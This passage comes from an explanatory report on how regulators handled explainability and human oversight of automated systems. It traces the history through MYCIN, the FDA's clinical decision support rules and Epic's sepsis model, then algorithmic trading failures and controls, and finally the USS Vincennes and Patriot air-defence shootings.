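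MYCIN never came into routine use, mostly for reasons unrelated to its explanations. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of the team's account, lists several practical obstacles. Most doctors were satisfied with the way they chose antibiotics. To consult MYCIN, a doctor had to find a free terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. A session could take 30 minutes to an hour. Two of the project's infectious disease experts were leaving Stanford, and money to extend the rules was hard to find. The team stopped developing MYCIN in 1978, and new antibiotics soon made its knowledge out of date.

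The same researchers did better with ONCOCIN, a program for managing chemotherapy, which a Stanford clinic began using in May 1981. It replaced a form that doctors had filled in by hand, and took five to seven minutes to use. Doctors said they valued explanations most, but they would only use a program that fit into their working day. Competition from programs whose reasoning was harder to follow doesn't appear among the reasons for MYCIN's failure.

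### From "competent human intervention" to the Cures Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which a 1976 law defines broadly enough to include software that helps diagnose or treat disease. A company usually has to notify the agency, or get its approval, before selling a device that poses more than a low risk.

In 1987 the FDA published a draft policy that exempted several kinds of software from this duty. *FDA regulations and prescription digital therapeutics* (Watson, Chapman and colleagues, 2023) lists four: general-purpose products, programs that practitioners wrote for their own use, programs for teaching and research, and programs that left room for "competent human intervention". A second draft in 1989 kept the same exemptions. *Genetic database software as medical devices* quotes the FDA's reasoning that a clinician could use her judgment and experience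 to check the software's output before it affected anyone's health.

MYCIN would probably have qualified for the exemption. The policy required that a doctor be able to intervene, but it didn't require software to show its reasoning, and a doctor can intervene by ignoring advice she doesn't understand. The policy assumed that doctors would be able to understand the software's reasoning, which was sensible when most medical programs used rules that a specialist could recognise.

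The FDA withdrew the policy in 2005. BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report's *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* says the agency did so because medical software had advanced so much since 1989, and that the withdrawal left companies unsure which products counted as devices. Scrip's *US FDA readies to put fingerprints on mobile medical apps* adds that regulators had come to consider a single policy for all medical software impractical. Both articles attribute the change to technology, and neither mentions competition between companies.

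Congress filled part of the gap with the 21st Century Cures Act, which became law in December 2016. It concerns clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians recommendations about a patient. Such software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
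2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnosis or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
4. It is intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Suppose a program reads a kidney patient's diagnosis and test results and lists the treatments that clinical guidelines recommend. If it shows the doctor which guideline it used and how her patient meets the criteria, it can be exempt. If the company removes that information, the program counts as a device, even though its recommendations haven't changed.

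The company can still sell the second version if it meets the FDA's requirements for devices, which may mean submitting evidence before the product goes on sale. The fourth criterion therefore makes reviewability a condition of the exemption, and Congress never required medical software in general to be explainable. By contrast, the credit rules require a lender to give reasons for a refusal however thoroughly it has tested its scorecard.

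The arrangement should also reduce the competitive pressure to drop explanations. Unlike the two lenders in the earlier example, a medical software company that drops them takes on the cost and delay of regulation, while a rival that keeps them can go straight to market. But this only works if the FDA treats unexplained software as a device. Otherwise, a company can avoid both the explanation and the review.

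Another weakness of the wording is that it sets a standard based on what the software is *intended* to let clinicians do. A program can meet that standard even if few clinicians ever open the page that explains its advice.

### How the FDA read the four criteria

The FDA took almost six years to settle on an interpretation. When it published a first draft in December 2017, Brennan reported in *FDA Backs Off From Regulating Certain Types of Health Software* that its commissioner said software would generally be exempt if providers could independently review the basis for its recommendations. The draft itself was stricter. It required that a user be able to reach the same recommendation on her own, which would rule out any program that found patterns she couldn't find herself. *Genetic database software as medical devices* describes a worry that inscrutable algorithms were making the old exemption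 for checkable advice less and less meaningful.

The FDA issued a second draft in September 2019, after complaints that the requirements were out of proportion to the risks of some software. This draft sorted products by risk, according to *Clinical Decision Support and New Regulatory Frameworks for Medical Devices*. The final version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022), dropped the risk categories and focused on the four criteria. A new version replaced it in January 2026.

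The 2022 guidance relies heavily on the idea of automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated suggestion too much. The FDA considered this more likely when software offers a single answer, so it decided that a specific output was a directive to the clinician and failed the third criterion. A program that ranks several approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient could be exempt, but one that names a single drug could not. A program that gives a risk score, such as the probability that a patient has a particular disease, also counts as a device, even if it shows its calculation clearly.

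Software that supports urgent decisions fails the third and fourth criteria, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. An alarm for sepsis or stroke therefore counts as a device.

The rule on urgency is the more convincing of the two, because an explanation can't protect a patient if nobody has time to read it. The rule on single answers is harder to defend, because one recommendation with a clear reason may be easier to check than a ranked list of six, and a hurried doctor may just take the first option listed.

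For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommended that companies describe in plain language what information the software uses, how its logic works, what data they developed it on and how it performed in validation studies. The software should also show the clinician relevant facts about the patient, including any missing data. The agency expected this even when the software was complex or proprietary, though companies could keep their code secret.

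One of the FDA's examples shows how hard it could be to qualify for the exemption. An imaginary program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using the patient's medical record and the radiologist's written report. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and its label summarizes its performance. The program still doesn't qualify, because the doctor can't tell which parts of the record it considered, whether the developers kept the test data separate from the training data, or which variables mattered most in her patient's case. Unlike the other two gaps, the one about test data concerns how far anyone should trust the program at all, rather than a particular recommendation. The FDA was therefore asking for some evidence of testing as part of the explanation.

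Lawyers who advise the industry objected quickly. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) warned that several types of software exempt under the 2019 draft no longer qualified. Cooley's *FDA Latest Twist on Digital Health Oversight Brings Big Shift* (2023) argued that the FDA had added conditions that Congress hadn't written into the law. Cooley had a point, since the Act mentions neither single answers nor urgency. But a company with no competitors would have equal reason to complain about the agency's authority and the reach of its rules, so these objections are poor evidence that competition was putting pressure on explanation requirements.

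### Imaging software and evidence of performance

The exemption never covered the largest group of medical AI products. Software that analyses a medical image fails the first criterion, so making it easier to understand does not exempt it. HIMSS's *An Overview of Clinical Decision Support Software* (2024) counts more than 450 AI-based devices that the FDA authorised in five years, about 400 of them for radiology.

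Most moderate-risk software reaches the market by one of two routes. A company can show that its product is substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on sale. If no such product exists, it can use the "de novo" route, which Watson and colleagues say requires clinical data showing that the device is safe and effective. That product can then serve as the comparison for later ones. Neither route requires that a radiologist be able to follow how a neural network identified a suspected tumour in an image.

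Competition probably doesn't explain why Congress kept image-analysing software regulated as a device in the Cures Act, since the FDA had already treated it as one for many years. The technical difficulty of giving reasons for the software's output explains more. A radiologist can look at the same scan and judge whether the software has marked a real abnormality, but nobody has a list of eight or twelve pixel measurements that would serve as reasons the way a scorecard's factors do.

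Companies therefore have an uneven incentive to make their products' advice checkable, because doing so can help them avoid a regulatory review if the product analyzes medical records but not if it analyzes scans.

### A sepsis model that spread before outsiders tested it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save the patient. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, offered a model that calculated a sepsis score from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence of its accuracy. Wong and colleagues (2021) independently evaluated the model's accuracy in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

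The researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 843 of these and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33%. Its AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

The model also produced many false alarms. It flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but only about one in eight of these involved a patient with sepsis. Correct alerts often added little because clinicians had already begun treatment. Only 183 of the flagged stays involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

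The study covered one hospital system, and Epic objected that it did not account for the adjustments hospitals make before they start using the model. But a hospital can only adjust the model sensibly if it measures how well the model works on its own patients. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures suggests how far the model could fall short at hospitals that did not measure this.

Epic's model succeeded where MYCIN had failed because it was convenient. It ran inside software that doctors already had open, so nobody needed to retype laboratory results. It was also simple enough to explain, because it used a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as a credit scorecard does. But the details were proprietary. Competition may have given Epic a reason to keep them secret, though a company might guard a product it had paid to develop even without a close rival.

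Before the 2022 guidance, the regulatory status of predictive tools of this kind was unclear, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Bradley Merrill Thompson Quoted in Software to Predict Risk of Sepsis Stroke*. A supplier could sell a sepsis alert that was too urgent for doctors to review properly and whose performance the FDA had not examined. The Cures Act was written on the assumption that either doctors or the FDA would check the software.

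### Should medicine ask for explanations or for validation?

The Epic model's main fault was that it missed two cases in three, and even a perfect explanation of each alert would not have revealed this. A doctor might have learned that a patient's heart rate and temperature had raised her score, and found that sensible, but only a test on thousands of patients could show how often the model missed cases.

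Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a general case along these lines in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021). They criticised post hoc explanations of individual decisions. A common type is the heat map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. If a heat map highlights part of a lung on a chest X-ray, the doctor still doesn't know what in that area influenced the result. It might have been a sign of pneumonia or an irrelevant feature of the picture. She has to guess, and she will tend to assume it was whatever she would have looked for herself. The explanation then increases her confidence without giving her any better reason for it.

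Ghassemi and colleagues argue that current explanation methods cannot reassure a doctor or patient about a single decision. They recommend thorough validation on varied groups of patients instead. Doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they work. They still see a use for explanation methods when developers look for faults in a model or audit its behaviour across many cases.

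One reply, following Rudin, is to replace the opaque model with an interpretable one. A doctor using MYCIN could see the actual rule and disagree with it. This is a good answer for software that works from medical records, such as Epic's model, but a much weaker one for software that reads scans.

Another reply is that validation can miss errors that people can spot in a legible model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A rule-based model learned from the records that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true only because hospitals treated them so intensively. A program that used this pattern to decide who could go home might have killed people. The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers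 chose not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that they couldn't see.

Tests on past records would not have caught the mistake. Other hospitals also gave asthma patients intensive care, so the dangerous rule would have made predictions more accurate there too. A trial that measured what happened to patients after doctors followed the software's advice could have found the mistake, but might have harmed some of those patients. In this case, a readable rule was a cheaper and safer protection.

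The choice therefore depends partly on which error is more likely. Validation is better at finding a model that performs badly overall, such as Epic's. Having someone with medical knowledge read the model is better at finding a rule that is accurate in the data but dangerous in use. A doctor at the bedside can rarely do either, but she can use information about the patient that the software lacks. The FDA's modest request that software point out missing data may therefore be more useful to her than a heat map.

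## Algorithmic trading, 2005 to 2026: rules on limits and testing, without a duty to give reasons

In algorithmic trading, the people who want explanations are the trading firm's managers and the regulators, generally after something has gone wrong. No applicant is turned down, and the firm on the other side of a trade usually doesn't know who it dealt with and has no particular claim to know why the trade was made. If competition drives out explanations in any field, it ought to do so in trading, because delay costs more there than almost anywhere else.

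### Why microseconds matter

Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares in a New York fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at $400.02 each. In Chicago, the price of futures on the same index jumps, and the fund's shares are now worth $400.10. The firm hurries to cancel its stale offer while other firms hurry to buy. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If a buyer's order arrives before the cancellation, the buyer gains 8 cents a share, or $80 on 1,000 shares, at the expense of the firm that made the offer.

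Every firm in this race sees the same public price, and the winner is the one that reacts first. Economists call this latency arbitrage, latency being the delay before a firm responds. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied it using this pair of prices. The median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the Richmond Fed's account of the study notes that the opportunities stayed just as profitable. They were worth about $75 million a year. Although spending on faster cables and microwave links hadn't increased the total profit available, each firm still had to match its rivals, like the two lenders in the earlier game.

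Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a tenth of a second and then fill them together at a single price. A firm 10 microseconds (millionths of a second) faster than its rivals would have an advantage only if news arrived in the last ten-thousandth of the interval. The rest of the time, firms would have to compete on price.

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so researchers can't use them to measure how common these races are. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) instead uses London Stock Exchange records that include the losers' messages. The sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

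The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner usually led by 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after the losing one, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order. The average race was worth about £2, yet races made up 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. They also estimate that races in the world's stock markets are worth about $5 billion a year, but this figure is rough because they extrapolated it from nine weeks on one exchange.

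A safeguard makes a firm lose races to trade first only if it delays the firm's orders. If an automatic check takes 20 microseconds and rivals do without it, the firm that runs the check will lose many races it would otherwise have won. An explanation can be given after the race is over. Competition on speed therefore gives traders a strong motive to resist checks on their orders but little motive to resist explaining them later. It may even favour simple algorithms, because a program that must respond within microseconds has no time for elaborate calculations.

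### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated this "flash crash" together. They concluded that one investor had triggered it by trying to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts. The investor's algorithm sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*.

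After a minute in which 100,000 contracts changed hands, such a program would sell 9,000. Selling more when trading is heavy makes sense if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon it didn't. The regulators' report found that fast trading firms were passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 on net. All of this counted as volume, so the algorithm could sell faster even as the price fell.

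An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price began to recover. The pause worked even though nobody yet knew why the price was falling.

Staff at the CFTC and SEC took 147 days to publish their final report on the market crash of 6 May 2010. Their preliminary findings came out on 18 May and the final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). They had to ask the exchanges for the data, which The Fiscal Times says caused a delay of nearly five months. Thomases's *A Step in the Right Direction* describes dozens of regulators sifting through separate records that didn't match and were sometimes wrong, to reconstruct a few hours of trading. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, called it unacceptable that the agency could not easily reconstruct trading after a problem.

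The selling algorithm was easy to understand, since its main rule fits in one sentence. But investigators lacked a usable record of how thousands of other orders had interacted with it, and they would have needed that record to explain the crash even if every firm had explained its own algorithm perfectly. An explanation before the sale might have been more useful, because someone might have noticed the danger of selling at any price.

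### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 a single firm's software failed so quickly that no later explanation could have limited the damage. Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. The SEC's October 2013 order against the firm describes what happened:

1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it in the software that sent orders to exchanges. In 2005 programmers moved the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and they didn't test the old function again.
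2. In July 2012 Knight added code for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The new code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers, and nobody checked.
3. On 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's system sent employees 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
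4. When trading began at 9:30, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and activated Power Peg. It kept sending orders to the market because it couldn't tell that it had already bought or sold enough.
5. Employees tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the other seven servers. That activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Within about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million, and the SEC fined it $12 million.

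The code was legible enough for investigators to determine later exactly why it had failed, but that didn't help on the morning itself, when employees misidentified the cause and made the problem worse. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. A working limit would probably have stopped the losses very early.

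### Limits, tests and labels

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already covered this kind of failure. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to use pre-trade risk controls, which are automatic limits that block orders before they reach the market. The controls must stop orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat earlier orders. The broker must control these limits itself and review them regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The case against Knight was the first the SEC brought under the rule.

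The rule also ended "naked access", in which a broker let a customer send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them. Fast traders valued this because checks take time. The regulator imposed a delay in a business where microseconds determine who profits, and the requirement has lasted. As with the notices lenders must send, it helps that the duty covers every competitor, though brokers can still compete to make their checks faster.

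The European Union went further with MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, which has applied since January 2018. Firms must test algorithms away from the live market before using them, and must check that their systems can handle twice the heaviest message traffic of the previous six months. They must be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and must record who changed an algorithm, who approved the change and when.

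European firms must also identify, in the record of each order, any algorithm that decided to trade or carried out the trade. After a sudden price fall, a supervisor can therefore pick out every order that came from the same program, even if the firm runs hundreds of programs.

Two of the EU duties come closer to requiring explanations. A firm's compliance staff must have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work. A national supervisor can also demand a description of the firm's trading strategies, along with their limits and test results. A supervisor can use these rules to learn what a strategy is for and how it generally behaves, but they don't require the firm to give a reason for each order. The EU's AI Act, which gives refused borrowers a right to an explanation, doesn't list trading as a high-risk use.

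European supervisors have focused on whether the limits work. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines, and the trader could dismiss them all without scrolling down. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in 2024 for its weak controls.

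Like Knight's 97 emails, the 711 warnings alerted people to a problem but did not stop the order. The European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national supervisors, began a joint review of firms' pre-trade controls in January 2024. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published its own review of trading firms' algorithm controls in August 2025. Neither review created a duty to give reasons for individual trades.

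### What a record of orders can show

US regulators responded to the difficulty of reconstructing events mainly by creating the Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders in shares and options. For decades the SEC had collected trading data by sending brokers questionnaires on blue paper, which it replaced with an electronic version in the late 1980s. Separate audit trails for different markets followed. The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), which set out the final rule, said that regulators still had to "cobble together disparate data" from incomplete systems.

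The SEC proposed the database 20 days after the flash crash, but an SEC official told Markets Media that the agency had largely prepared the proposal beforehand. The SEC had already seen a problem in trading becoming faster and spreading across many venues, and the crash gave it a vivid example.

The database tracks each order from its creation through any changes, routing or cancellation to its execution. If a firm buys shares in a fund and sells the matching futures moments later, an investigator might guess that the firm is exploiting a price gap, though the database covers only the purchase of the fund shares. The order history is therefore evidence about a strategy, but it doesn't include the instructions or calculations that produced the order.

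This matters most when the same orders could have an innocent or a dishonest purpose. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. He had placed large sell orders on the day of the flash crash, but the regulators' 2010 report had not identified spoofing as a cause, and how much he contributed remains in dispute. Honest traders also cancel most of their orders, so a list of cancellations couldn't prove what he intended, and the authorities also relied on his messages to software developers about how he wanted his program to behave. He pleaded guilty in 2016.

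The records can also be too imprecise to show which of two events came first. The SEC's latest proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). That is at least 5,000 times the usual winning margin in the London races. An exchange can still rank the messages that reach its own computers, but investigators can't rely on two brokers' clocks to show which firm acted first. European rules set a stricter limit of 100 microseconds for high-frequency firms, but that is still ten times a typical margin.

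The SEC approved the industry's plan for the database in 2016, and the exchanges reported that it was fully working in July 2024, fourteen years after the flash crash. The plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) compares the original estimate of $55.8 million a year in running costs with a 2025 budget of more than $248 million.

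The industry objected strongly to the cost. In July 2025 a federal court invalidated the funding plan after Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade group sued. The SEC responded that September by reducing the system's costs (Bloomberg Law, *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win*, 2025). The exchanges' 2026 budget fell to about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate.

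Privacy was the other complaint. The American Securities Association, which represents regional financial firms, called the database a "honeypot" for hackers because it held investors' personal details. The SEC gradually let the exchanges stop collecting names, addresses and dates of birth, and made the change permanent in January 2026. Regulators can still trace the orders, but they must use older systems to identify some of the customers.

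On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that brokers and exchanges would have to supply substantially the same information as before. Citadel, Nasdaq and the main brokers' association had all supported public funding. The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027, and its chairman, Paul Atkins, has said the transition would probably not be complete until late 2027, according to FTF News.

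The audit trail has therefore lost some information about customers while keeping most of what it records about orders. Cost and privacy explain the changes well. If firms had mainly feared losing business to competitors who didn't report, they would have had little reason to accept continued reporting as long as taxpayers paid for the database. Faster and more frequent quoting has also made the record more expensive to keep. The median number of options quotes a day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion by March 2025.

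### The fight over source code

In 2015 the CFTC unanimously proposed Regulation Automated Trading, which would have required pre-trade risk controls at the trading firm, the broker that handled its orders, and the exchange. Some trading firms would have had to register with the agency for the first time. They would also have had to keep the source code for their algorithms and hand it over on request, without a subpoena.

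The agency received 54 letters about the proposal and another 19 after a public meeting in June 2016. Exchanges and trade associations objected to the three layers of controls, to registration and to the source code provision. That November the CFTC issued a revised version, which would have required controls at the exchange and at either the firm or its broker. It would also have required the commissioners to approve any demand for source code made without a subpoena. The revision drew 27 more letters, and many of the objections remained.

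The argument for giving the CFTC access to trading code was that the agency could already inspect registered firms' books without going to court, and that an algorithm's code records how a firm trades much as a ledger records what it traded. An investigator could see from the code that a program ignored prices or still contained an unused function, without waiting for the firm to describe it. Keeping old versions would matter too, since a firm might replace faulty code within hours of a failure.

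Opponents of letting the CFTC obtain trading code without a subpoena argued that the code may be a firm's most valuable property. A firm that receives a subpoena can contest it and make the agency justify the demand to a judge. Without a subpoena, the firm loses much of that protection, and a leak from the agency could reveal its strategy to competitors. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the provision "significant, and likely unconstitutional, overreach" in a statement published with the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020).

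Source code would also have explained less than either side's arguments might suggest. To find out why a program placed a particular order, an investigator also needs its settings and the market data it received at that moment. If the program relies on machine learning, much of its behaviour depends on numbers it learned from past data, which are not in the source code. The proposal would have given regulators only part of the material for an explanation and left them to work out the rest.

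In June 2020 the CFTC withdrew both versions by three votes to two. It said it would not pursue proposals that forced firms to reveal source code without a subpoena. The two dissenters, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, objected to abandoning the rest of the plan but didn't defend the source code provision. Berkovitz conceded that parts of the plan "may have been a bridge too far", and Behnam accepted that firms had raised valid concerns.

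In its place the majority proposed three general principles for exchanges, which the CFTC adopted that December. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruption from electronic trading, must apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and must report significant disruptions. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that a detailed list of controls drawn up in 2015 would have become outdated as technology changed. Quintenz thought exchanges and traders already had good reason to protect themselves, and cited an industry survey that found controls were widely used. Behnam replied that the new principles only described what exchanges already did. He pointed to a tenfold surge in data from one interest-rate futures market in autumn 2019, which he thought mandatory limits on messages could have prevented.

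The withdrawal notice lists no objection that the rules would slow trading down, though some firms may have raised it, since the notice condenses 100 letters into a few sentences. Which rules survived is also evidence against speed as the cause. Pre-trade controls, which can delay an order, were already law for stockbrokers and common practice in futures. Even the dissenters wouldn't defend access to source code, which doesn't delay orders. If firms had mainly worried about being slower than their competitors, the controls should have been the harder rule to keep.

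Secrecy explains the source code dispute better. It is connected to rivalry, since code is worth hiding partly because competitors could copy it. But the rule would have exposed all the registered firms to the same risk, so they weren't asking for relief from a burden that their competitors avoided. The majority's preference for broad principles over detailed rules, and Quintenz's confidence in market incentives, explain much of the rest.

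Regulation Automated Trading was never adopted, so its withdrawal did not take away any explanation that regulators could previously demand. The evidence of who opposed it and why is unusually clear.

### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

The SEC came closer to asking for explainable models in July 2023, when it proposed rules on software that brokers and investment advisers use to influence customers. For example, an app might learn which prompts lead people to trade more often. More trading earns the broker money but may harm the customer. The rules would have required firms to identify such conflicts of interest and eliminate them or neutralise their effect.

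A firm can't easily find a conflict of interest if it doesn't know what its model is optimising. The SEC said that opacity would be no excuse, and suggested that some firms might need to build explainability features into their models or restrict how they used them. The explanation would have been for the firm's own use, and customers would have gained no right to reasons.

Brokers and advisers complained that the definition of the technology was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and argued that existing rules already dealt with conflicts of interest. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, after a change of administration, along with 13 others on subjects ranging from cybersecurity to shareholder votes. Because the SEC withdrew so many proposals at once, the decision is better evidence that its new leaders disliked their predecessors' rules in general than that competitive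 pressure affected explainable models in particular.

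## Automated weapons, 1988 to 2023: rules on human judgment and traceable AI

In air and missile defence, the speed of the incoming weapon determines how long a crew has to decide whether to fire. The crew may die if it stops to find out why a radar track looks hostile, but may kill the wrong people if it fires without checking. US forces killed the wrong people this way in 1988 and again in 2003, long before weapons used modern machine learning.

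### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and displays them on screens. Aegis also recorded its data, so investigators could compare the recordings with what the crew remembered. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings and his superiors' comments.

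The airliner left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used, 27 minutes behind schedule. Aegis tracked it climbing steadily and recorded a transponder code of the type civilian aircraft send, but the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter descending towards them.

The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with an operator's mistake. He selected the airliner on his console as it took off and used a separate device to query its transponder. The area the device queried stayed in place unless he moved it by hand, and he left it near the airfield for almost 90 seconds. There the device probably picked up a military code from an aircraft on the ground. He reported a possible F-14, and a colleague added that label to the track on the ship's large screens. A label could hold only 24 characters, too few to include the evidence for it.

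Shortly before the ship fired, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser, whose console would also have shown the climb, passed the reports on without checking them. The large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers, couldn't show altitude, and he usually left the smaller readouts to operators who he thought read them better.

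Fogarty calculated that Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who reviewed the findings, concluded that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun until the aircraft was about ten miles away. When one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to show he had heard.

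Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. He attributed the crew's errors partly to stress and to "scenario fulfillment", an unconscious tendency to fit new information to one's expectations. Crist thought the last report of falling altitude may have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive. Although the military was investigating itself and found nobody culpable, the recordings are strong evidence that the false altitude reports came from people.

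An explanation requirement would hardly have applied, because Aegis hadn't made the mistaken judgment. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. The crew needed an easier way to check a few facts. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the transponder query follow the selected aircraft. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the displays would change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

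### Two Patriot shootings

The Patriot air defence system, which the US Army introduced in the 1980s, has a much larger role in deciding what to shoot. It classifies objects it tracks on radar by how they move and whether they answer an electronic request for identification. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise the shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

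The Patriot missile system's automatic mode came out of the Cold War. John Hawley, an army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) a contractor's engineer saying that its logic came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, and the army at first instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to engage Iraqi Scud missiles too quickly for people to control each step.

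Military rivalry therefore explains why the automatic mode existed and why the army began to use it, but not what the army did next. Hawley says apparent success against the Scuds made the army complacent, and that it then gave operators less training and put less experienced people in the crews.

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The Tornado didn't answer the identification request, probably because its identification equipment had lost power without warning the airmen.

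The crew couldn't tell from the symbol how loosely Patriot defined an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered the many types in use worldwide, not just the few Iraq might have had, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The crew also had few ways to check the classification. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used.

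The British board listed eight contributory factors, including Patriot's classification criteria, the Patriot crew's training and the Tornado's faulty equipment. American investigators put more weight on the fault in the Tornado, and found that the Patriot crew had followed procedure and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to the US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Neither inquiry blamed the crew for disobeying a rule. They had reacted quickly and trusted the system, as the army had trained them to do.

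Commanders then tried to add a human check by keeping the launchers on standby. Patriot stayed in automatic mode but couldn't fire until someone made a launcher ready. In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. An officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, his order caused a launch. With no missile to hit, the interceptor struck a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

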